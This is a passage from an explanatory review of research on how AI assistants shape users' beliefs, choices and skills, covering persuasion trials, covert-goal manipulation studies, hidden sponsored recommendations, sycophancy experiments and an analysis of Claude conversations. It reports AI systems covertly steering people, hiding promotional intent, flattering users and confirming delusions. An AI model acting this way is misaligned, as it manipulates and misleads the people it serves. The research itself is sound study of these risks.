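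| Who did the persuading | Average gain in agreement over the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13 to 14 points |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation, with prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters lost, the researchers gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They were a point more persuasive after the coaching, but the difference could be due to chance.

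The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited it to short messages at a debater's pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly, rather than from special insight into people. A four-sentence summary of the swimming pool vote has little room for that much information. However, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points against 5.4), which would matter if two years of summaries left Denise knowing less about how her town pays for things.

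The AI influenced behavior as well as opinions. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. But the researchers had told the AI to persuade, and they measured opinions as soon as the conversation ended. The results indicate what a provider could achieve if it wanted to persuade people, but not how often assistants try to.

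*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, came closer to testing an assistant with a hidden aim. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to put more into the riskier fund, but was told not to deceive them or invent facts. The rest talked to the same model, which was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear.

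The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who started out against the side the cards or the AI favoured.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was very persuasive about investments but did poorly on health. On supplements, the version with only a covert goal was no better than the cards at changing people's minds. Among people who already leaned its way, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen their view (50 per cent against 58). Actions changed less than opinions. In the investment studies, 60 per cent of people who had talked to the covert-goal version staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who had read cards. The AI didn't detectably change what people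 did about supplements, and a small rise in donations to political causes could have been due to chance.

The model used manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of its replies when told to and in 9 per cent when given only a goal, but on most measures the two versions had similar effects. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Another AI counted the tactics, and it agreed with human labellers on only 57 per cent of a set of harder examples. If the result holds more widely, a rule against guilt trips would leave most of the influence in place, such as the influence of the summary that gives Denise four true sentences about cost.

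The main weakness is that the comparison cards were slanted too, so the studies measured what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading. A neutral assistant might also have changed many people's minds about the funds, just by answering their questions. Akbulut and her co-authors suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. The funds and supplements were invented, and participants could lose at most a small bonus. Results also differed between India and the two Western countries, so findings from one country may not apply to another.

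### Sponsored suggestions

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment most like Denise's grocery basket. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI agent. Without telling them, the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Of those who used the search engine, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book, barely above the 20 per cent expected by chance, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who used an AI agent that promoted the sponsored books.

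Most people didn't notice the promotion, and fewer than 10 per cent detected it when the researchers told the AI to hide its intent. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect, much as in the invented pasta sauce example. This result is a reason to worry about relying on labels, though it doesn't prove that they have no effect.

Some of the difference may come from the task. A person who picks the wrong free e-book loses very little, so taking a suggestion could be a sensible way to save time. The sponsored books were also no worse than the others on average, since the researchers chose them at random. The AI group got both a conversation and an effort to sell, so the headline comparison can't show how much each contributed.

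Users may be able to protect themselves with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that one such prompt defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, although the study involved no human shoppers. But the user has to be in the conversation to give the prompt. When Denise's assistant fills her basket while she is at work, she sees only the sauce it chose.

### Advice about other people

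In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI takes the user's side in a personal dispute. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a web forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

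They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The agreeable version of the AI approved about as often as leading commercial models do, so this test is closer to ordinary use than the experiments in which researchers gave an AI something to sell.

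People who had talked to the agreeable AI about a real conflict rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, a rise of 25 per cent. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by half a point, or 10 per cent. The effects were roughly two to three times as large when people only imagined the dispute. People seem harder to sway about their own quarrels, so experiments with imagined disputes may overstate the effect. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones.

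The agreeable replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may help explain the result. People's judgements of the dispute didn't detectably change when the reply had a warm, human-like tone or when they were told an AI had written it, although they trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. So a cooler tone or an AI label probably wouldn't help Denise much if the assistant still told her that putting off her sister was reasonable.

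Participants rated the agreeable AI's answers as 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. A provider that trained on such ratings would therefore favour the agreeable version, which made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The outcomes were also mostly stated intentions, and nobody checked whether participants ever called the people they had fallen out with.

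Some evidence suggests that people act on AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. People may overstate how much they followed, and advice can be popular without helping them. They also don't seem to accept it blindly. In another experiment the paper cites, fewer people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. That offers some protection against poor advice, but less when a bad suggestion comes with a plausible reason, such as a suggestion to skip choir because a report is due.

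### Managing without the AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people to test whether they had lost anything they used to be able to do, which none of the experiments above had tested. About half the participants worked through a set of problems with a sidebar containing GPT-5, which already had the answers, and the rest worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip any problem, and neither mistakes nor skipping cost them money.

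| Test | People analysed | Solved after losing the AI | Solved by those who never had it | Skipped after losing the AI | Skipped by those who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the fractions experiments, people solved more problems than the comparison group while they had the AI. In all three experiments, people who had used the AI solved fewer problems than the comparison group once it was removed. They also skipped more, which Liu and her co-authors take as a sign that they had become less persistent. In the improved fractions test, however, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

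The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Weak students therefore stayed in the AI group but were excluded from the other. The second experiment screened people with a short test beforehand instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate for fractions.

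Part of that gap may reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. The people without the AI had just worked through 11 similar problems and seen the right answer whenever they made a mistake. Most of the AI group had asked for the answers directly, and they did worse on the final problems than on their first test. Those who had asked for hints did slightly better than on their first test. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who never used it did best, so the comparison may partly reflect who likes to work things out.

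This result resembles Denise's trouble with planning a week, but she already knew how to plan one before she had an assistant, and ten minutes without practice won't make her forget. The experiment suggests only that a person who has just had easy answers may do worse and give up sooner when the answers stop. It tested people immediately, so the effect could have worn off within a few hours, or grown if they had gone back to the AI every day.

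How the AI helps may matter as much as whether it helps. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but didn't remove it. This slightly supports Koralus's preference for assistants that ask questions, at least when the user wants to learn. Someone who only wants her taxes done might reasonably prefer a direct answer.

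### The willingness to say "I don't know"

AI advice can also make people too ready to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI in the study nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it would be a mistake rather than a sensible way to save effort.

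In the first of five experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When no money was at stake, people with the AI got about 9 per cent of the questions right, while people without it got about 27 per cent. So besides encouraging people to guess instead of leaving a blank, the AI must have led some of them away from answers they would have got right. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people working alone.

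In the second experiment, paying people 10 cents for each right answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one didn't clearly make them more willing to decline. In the third, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question. Those with the AI then declined 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, asked it for help less often and got more answers right. People without the AI also declined more often when money was at stake. The researchers had predicted that having an AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three tests supported this. People still seem able to judge for themselves when they have a reason to.

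In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people had asked for it. With no money at stake, people declined 35 per cent of questions without the AI and 1 per cent with it. Of the five experiments, this is the closest to a morning briefing, which arrives before Denise has formed her own view. If her assistant tells her that nothing in her inbox is urgent, she may not notice that she doesn't know whether that is true.

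But assistants on sale are right much more often than the AI in these experiments. If Denise's assistant correctly tells her when her insurance expires, she should stop saying that she doesn't know. Marcoccia and her co-authors accept that nobody has tested whether people give up their doubts to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. People might do so even more readily, since a good record gives them grounds for trust, and they would then be less likely to catch the occasional mistake. All five experiments also used the same six questions, about things few people have much reason to care about, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

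Marcoccia's participants became less willing to leave a question blank while they had an AI, and some of Liu's became more willing to skip a problem after losing access to one. People may have come to expect an answer to be available, which would explain both findings, but neither team tested that explanation directly.

### Weeks instead of minutes

A few studies have followed people for longer. In a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers measured emotional dependence and problematic use, and examined how these related to loneliness. They stress that a chatbot's effects can vary considerably with someone's personality and how much they see other people. The average result could therefore hide good or bad outcomes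 for a few lonely participants.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports on a month of conversations in which researchers varied how eager the AI was to form a relationship. More eager AI temporarily improved people's mood but brought no lasting benefit to their wellbeing. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people. The researchers did not assign topics at random, so the topic may not have caused the gap.

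Neither study offers much evidence that a month of using a chatbot changes people greatly, for better or worse. Developers can also design assistants to discourage dependence. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app that encourages students to spend time with other people, not only with the AI. An assistant designed this way would presumably tell Denise that the choir had missed her.

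These products all talk to people, but none of them runs a household. No trial of an assistant that manages everything has turned up so far, which is unsurprising because the main products only went on sale in autumn 2026. The evidence about such assistants therefore comes from experiments on simpler systems.

### From the laboratory to Denise's week

The experiments are strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions and choices within a single conversation. Several teams found this independently, with different models and on different topics, and the effects were sometimes large. The effects over years are much harder to predict. Suppose one weekly plan lowers Denise's interest in choir by 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100. If none of the effect fades, her interest will have fallen by 50 points after 50 weeks. If half the accumulated change wears off before each new plan, the total will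 never exceed 2 points. A one-week experiment would give the same result in both cases.

People might also learn to discount an assistant that has misled them, as they do with a newspaper whose slant they know, but only if they find out that it misled them. Marcoccia's participants did not find out, and most of Salvi's did not realise they had been misled.

Most of the experiments also left the final decision to the participant. For example, the AI recommended a book, and the person picked one. When an assistant that manages everything leaves a rehearsal out of Denise's plan, she has no advice to weigh or resist. This could make the assistant's influence stronger. It could also make it weaker in some ways, because someone who stays at home without being persuaded hasn't necessarily changed her mind about singing. We can't learn from experiments on conversation which effect is more common.

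These experiments also did not measure lasting changes in what people value. To do that, researchers would have to ask people about their values before they got an assistant and again long after the novelty had worn off.

A provider could list skipped activities for some users, chosen at random, and not for others, and add a third group that waits a year for access. At the end, everyone would plan an ordinary week without help and say what they most wanted from it. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of listing skipped activities. Comparing them with the waiting group would show the effect of having any assistant, provided that people in the waiting group didn't subscribe to a competitor.

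Such a trial would need real consent, because it might change participants' wishes in ways nobody could fully describe to them beforehand. It would also show only average effects. If the assistant that dropped activities people had skipped left 10 per cent fewer people wanting to sing, Denise still wouldn't know whether it had changed her own wish to sing.

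## Records of real use and users' own reports

People in an experiment talk to an AI because researchers asked them to, usually about a subject the researchers chose. To learn what people ask for on their own, researchers have to read records of ordinary use or question users. So far both kinds of evidence come mainly from chatbots, which had hundreds of millions of users before the first assistants that manage daily life went on sale. This evidence can't establish what the AI caused, because people weren't randomly assigned to use it, but it gives an idea of which decisions they hand over, how often, and whether they notice.

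### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Few outsiders could have studied so many private conversations, but the company has an interest in how the results look. The team published its rating instructions, so other providers could repeat the study on their own chatbots.

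The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In its example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she wouldn't do so herself. Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which might not express her view. In that last case she still knows the facts and cares about the forest, but her action doesn't fit her values. The reply to Denise's sister would be similar if Denise really wanted to go in March.

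Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment by itself. Most people with GPS can't navigate by the stars, but that hasn't given them false beliefs or made them act against their values. A lost skill counts only if the person needed it to see things accurately or to judge and act by her own values. The study treats deference the same way, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let another person decide. These exclusions keep the study from counting almost any satisfied user as disempowered, but they also mean that it measures something narrower than dependence. If Denise forgot how to plan a week, she would count as disempowered only if planning was how she worked out what mattered to her, and a transcript is unlikely to show that.

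Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this with seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, so that even an excellent doctor's patients are exposed to that potential.

### Rating the conversations

Each conversation received a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The upper two levels work roughly as follows.

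| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI who is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life |

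The description of severe action distortion potential comes close to describing the purpose of an assistant that manages all of someone's daily life. Only decisions that involve a person's values count, so Denise's grocery order wouldn't, but her Thursday evenings and her letters to her sister would. A provider whose product worked as intended could therefore score high on this scale. As with the doctor, a high score would be a reason to look more closely but wouldn't prove harm.

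The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, being unable to manage well without it, and being vulnerable, for instance because of a bereavement or a mental health crisis. As each factor became more severe, disempowerment potential mostly became more common, and so did signs of actual distortion. However, the same model produced all these ratings from the same transcripts, so part of the association could come from how it rates.

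That model was Claude Opus 4.5. A smaller model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 for Opus to rate. To protect users' privacy, nobody at Anthropic read the conversations in this sample. The team checked Opus against a person's ratings of 50 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback with ratings of their own. Opus matched the person's rating in 74 per cent of these and came within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases.

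Errors could have pushed the results in either direction. In a separate test, the smaller model threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential, which would make the published rates slightly too low. False alarms would make the rates too high, and they have a large effect when the thing being counted is rare. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for distorting beliefs. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations it read, roughly 550 of those 1,140 would be false alarms, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture and not precise rates.

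### Rare overall, common in private life

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot behaved like Claude, had similar users and held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

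Moderate cases were much more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5 per cent for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The overall average is low partly because so much of Claude's use is software development. An assistant that runs a household would deal with the riskier subjects much more often.

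The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the 8 per cent was spread evenly across users. Among 100 people who each talk to Claude about their relationships 100 times a year, everyone might have 8 such conversations, or 8 people might have only such conversations while the other 92 have none. The first pattern would call for a small change to everyone's assistant, and the second for help for a few people.

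When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it more often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", and seldom by inventing facts. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches as evidence. The distortions most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. When people asked for value judgements, Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. When they wanted help with actions, it wrote complete messages, most often for personal relationships. In one group of conversations, it supplied the emojis and told people how many hours to wait before replying.

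An assistant writing a user's messages in full is less alarming than one confirming a user's delusions, but it may be more common. To describe these patterns, the researchers drew on about 13,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' actions and about 7,200 with the same potential to distort their beliefs.

Nearly all of these users had asked for what they got, and they rarely objected to it. Denise's assistant, by contrast, left out choir without being asked. But the provider still influences how the model answers "what should I do?", because it can train the model to reply with an instruction, several options or a question. Someone who wants an instruction may not notice that the other answers were possible.

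### Signs that it really happened

Some conversations contained evidence of harm. The researchers looked for users who said they had acted on a false belief, or who regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). They found no such signs for value judgements.

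In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and later regretted it. The summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The people who had adopted false beliefs mostly had no regrets. Some of them had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages and still thought they had been right.

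Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. This is a good argument about regret but a weaker one about false beliefs, since Opus had only the transcript and couldn't find out, for example, whether a user's neighbour really was harassing him. The researchers also had only a handful of known cases for checking Opus's ratings of false beliefs.

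### Approval ratings and the rise during 2025

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers applied the same disempowerment ratings to more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

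Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs of a distorted action, which often included regret. So people seem to have marked Claude down mainly when they realised something had gone wrong. We can't tell from the ratings whether they would have preferred a more careful answer, because they never saw one. Some may have been glad to have the decision made for them, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

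Training on approval can reward an assistant for such answers, as the experiments with simulated users showed. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply, generated up to 32 answers to each and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model therefore favoured such answers less than the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't do much to prevent them.

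Disempowerment potential became more common in the feedback data over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 came out at about that time and may have contributed, but the rise continued over several months, whereas a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Personal subjects also took up a growing share of the conversations, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

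Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave feedback. To see how the second change could mislead, suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 400 are complaints about simple errors and 50 have disempowerment potential. If a better model makes fewer errors and 300 of the complaints disappear, the same 50 conversations rise from 5 per cent of the total to 7.1 per cent. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, so the trend doesn't prove that Claude was becoming more harmful.

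### Asking an oracle

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people phrase their questions to large language models (LLMs). People use an LLM as an oracle when they treat it as an authority on personal questions that have no checkable answer. The researchers pair each oracle request with an alternative that leaves more of the thinking to the user. The examples here are ones Denise might type.

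| Task | Oracle request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Interpreter: "Is my sister angry with me?" | Contextualiser: "What are some things she might have meant?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Am I selfish to say no?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see this?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I go in March?" | Strategist: "What are my options for March?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write her a reply." | Editor: "Make my draft warmer." |

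The wording of a request is only a rough guide to how much thinking someone has handed over. Someone who asks "Should I go in March?" may have nearly decided and want a second opinion, and someone who asks for options may take the first on the list. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what people did with the answers, and they don't say which questions are reasonable to hand over.

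They used another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the messages into these eight roles or a ninth category for everything else. Gemini agreed with each of two human experts more than 70 per cent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. They sorted two public collections. WildChat holds conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and they kept 60,376 of its messages after removing those with no personal element. ThoughtTrace has 8,526 messages that 1,058 people wrote to newer models. Only 18 per cent of the remaining WildChat messages and 38 per cent of the ThoughtTrace messages fitted any of the eight roles.

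Among those that did, the share of oracle requests varied widely by type of task. In both collections, it was more than 90 per cent for questions about understanding or judging. For choosing what to do, it was 44 per cent in WildChat and 45 per cent in ThoughtTrace, and for writing it was 56 and 52 per cent. The high share for understanding and judging may partly reflect how people ordinarily speak. People would also ask a friend "Is she angry with me?" rather than ask for a list of possible interpretations, and the friend would probably say that it was hard to tell.

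In ThoughtTrace, men made oracle requests more often than women, and people under 34 made them more often than older people. People who used AI at least once a week also made more of them than people who didn't use it regularly.

To follow the same people over time, the researchers had 52 Americans analyse their own ChatGPT or Claude histories with a special tool. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose over the period, with a correlation with time of 0.80. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfectly straight-line rise, so the figure measures how steady the rise was, not how large. Requests to interpret something rose most steadily (0.92), followed by requests for a decision (0.72). Requests for options fell (−0.63).

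The trends in WildChat were weaker. Requests to interpret and to judge both rose as a share of personal questions, each with a correlation of 0.55. As a share of all messages, only the rise in requests to interpret was statistically significant.

The 52 donors weren't typical users. Of 932 people who began the survey, 139 met the conditions, which included regular personal use of a chatbot, and 52 of those finished. The models also improved a great deal in those years, and people who get better answers to personal questions have a reason to ask more such questions. The histories are therefore consistent with both growing dependence and growing, justified trust.

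### What people think they ask for

Before seeing the analysis of their histories, the donors selected the roles they used AI for and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision fourth, when it was first. They ranked asking for different perspectives on a judgement second, when it was second to last.

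Most of the mistakes made people's use look better than it was. When an oracle role was among someone's three most common uses, that person left it out or ranked it near the bottom 48 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the other roles. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the habit grows too gradually for people to notice. People may also have remembered long, thoughtful exchanges better than quick questions, which would produce the same error.

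After seeing the analysis, 51 of the 52 accepted it as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One person said they felt "a little gross" about how often they had asked for instructions. Another said they asked AI to decide when they were stressed or facing big decisions, and went back to working things out themselves when life calmed down. This resembles how most people turn to friends and family, and it needn't be a loss of autonomy.

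When the researchers asked people how much they used AI, 25 said the amount was about right, 23 said it was more than they wanted and 4 said it was less. The most common plan, mentioned by 19 people, was to rely less on AI as an oracle. Seven wanted to use AI more. The researchers had been careful not to list any harms, but their tool labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". The first label is unflattering, so the labels may have caused some of the discomfort. Nobody checked whether the donors later changed their habits.

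### Why people ask AI and not each other

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether people treat an AI differently from a person. They asked 520 people to spend six to eight turns discussing a decision they were unsure about. Half knew they were talking to an AI, and the rest thought they were talking to another participant, who was really an AI playing a human.

| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
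|---|---|---|
| Messages that were oracle requests | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| People who sent at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| People who sent at least two | 38.3% | 20.5% |

Most of the difference came from requests for a decision. People may feel awkward about asking a stranger to make decisions for them, or may expect an AI to know better. But the AI playing a human probably also wrote in a different style, and people may make fewer requests of a chattier partner. Among those who knew it was an AI, people who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to send an oracle request, with 55 per cent higher odds for each standard deviation of warmth.

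The chatbot's own behaviour also made a small difference. The researchers analysed 95,405 messages from an earlier trial, in which 1,015 people used one of three chatbots over three weeks. Oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to a chatbot that flattered its users, 5.5 per cent to one that contradicted them and 4.4 per cent to a balanced one. The similarity between the first two suggests that people ask for more verdicts when an AI has strong opinions of either kind. Oracle requests to the flattering chatbot also increased during the three weeks. Those to the balanced one rose less steadily, and that rise could have been due to chance.

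A provider could therefore probably reduce such requests by making its assistant less opinionated, but users might not like the change. The researchers trained four small models to give less oracular answers and asked 200 people to compare these with the originals. People preferred the original answers at first, but chose the new ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The big commercial models seem to favour quick answers. When each model had to infer what a user wanted, the three commercial ones inferred a fast answer in 49 to 58 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 8 per cent for the smaller models.

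### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Usage logs don't show how it feels to need a chatbot. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly whether they were dependent on them. About a quarter, 74 people, agreed that they were. Three of the paper's six authors work at Microsoft.

On average, these 74 people disagreed with the statements in the questionnaires that psychologists have developed to measure dependence, so they did not score as dependent. Many of the statements draw on research on addiction or on emotional dependence between people. For example, typical members of both this group and the other group strongly disagreed that they were emotionally dependent on chatbots. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

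Participants described using chatbots constantly and for almost everything, partly to save time, and handing over things they used to do themselves, such as learning, deciding and calming down. A programmer said their coding skills had begun to fade because the job had turned from writing code into reviewing it. One student depended completely on AI to pass a maths class. Another participant felt almost "helpless" when facing a new problem without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn to solve it.

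Most of this is what Manzini and colleagues call dependence for skill or for knowledge and judgement, whereas several of the questionnaires mainly measure emotional dependence. A survey that used only those questionnaires would have missed most of what bothered these people. The loss of confidence seems especially important, because someone who can still plan a week but no longer believes they can will find it nearly as hard to leave an assistant as someone who has forgotten how.

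Those who felt dependent also used chatbots more often, typically several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Session length didn't clearly distinguish the two groups. If this holds for assistants, a reminder to take a break after a long session would miss people who consult one for 30 seconds at a time, 40 times a day.

Milton and colleagues collected reports from people who felt that a skill had faded, but didn't test anyone's skills. The participants were young, lived in one country and wrote short answers to an online form that asked directly about dependence. Some also described friends and relatives they considered dependent, and these descriptions tend to be harsher. For example, one person saw it as a sign of struggle that a parent had asked a chatbot for a daily routine for the children, though the parent might have said that the routine was good.

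### Where the logs and the surveys disagree

About 26 per cent of the young adults called themselves dependent. Sharma and colleagues based their analysis of reliance on 3,850 conversations rated moderate or severe, roughly 0.26 per cent of their sample. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the second is a share of conversations rather than people. A moderate rating also required the user to show difficulty functioning without the AI, which people rarely mention while they are getting help. The student who couldn't pass maths alone may have sent hundreds of messages that just said "solve this", and in a log these would look like any other student's homework requests.

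In the donated histories, by contrast, the log showed a habit that the users had missed. People seem to know when they would struggle without a chatbot, but they are poor at recalling what they ask it. So it makes sense to use surveys to find out how hard it would be for people to stop using a chatbot, and logs to find out what they have handed over to it.

They also differ on whether people are satisfied. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with disempowerment potential, yet 23 of the 52 donors thought they used AI too much. These were different people, but one person could easily hold both views. Denise might like each of a hundred weekly plans and still dislike having stopped planning. A provider that looks only at ratings of single answers would not learn about the second view.

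Agents that act by themselves will make the logs harder to interpret, because one instruction can lead to dozens of choices that never appear as requests. *LLMs as Oracles* leaves out tasks in which an AI acts for the user, and the Claude study dealt with conversations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents and their safety features, gave its highest autonomy rating to Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Comet carries out a task without stopping for approval, whereas ChatGPT's agent asked before sensitive steps.

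Counting requests could then make reliance on AI appear to fall when it has risen. Suppose Denise used to ask a chatbot what to cook five evenings a week, which makes 260 oracle requests a year. She now has an assistant with permission to plan her meals, so she no longer asks. By that measure she has stopped using AI as an oracle, although the assistant now chooses all her dinners.

Neither method would detect the missing rehearsals. The log would show that Denise accepted her weekly plan, and in a survey she would say she was satisfied. To notice the change, someone would have to compare her inbox and calendar with the assistant's plans over many months, and also know what she had wanted at the start. Such a record would be among the most intimate anyone could collect about her. The donation tool may offer a way around this, since the 52 donors sent the researchers only the labels on their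 messages, not the conversations. A similar tool could count the regular activities that had disappeared from Denise's plans, show her the list, and let her decide whether to share the number.

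## What developers' rules and the law require

Denise would probably have to rely on her provider's goodwill for a count of the activities that had dropped out of her plans. Companies that make AI models have published rules on how those models should treat users, and governments have begun to regulate how AI systems influence people. These documents show what companies promise and what governments demand, but tests are needed to find out whether an assistant complies.

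### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

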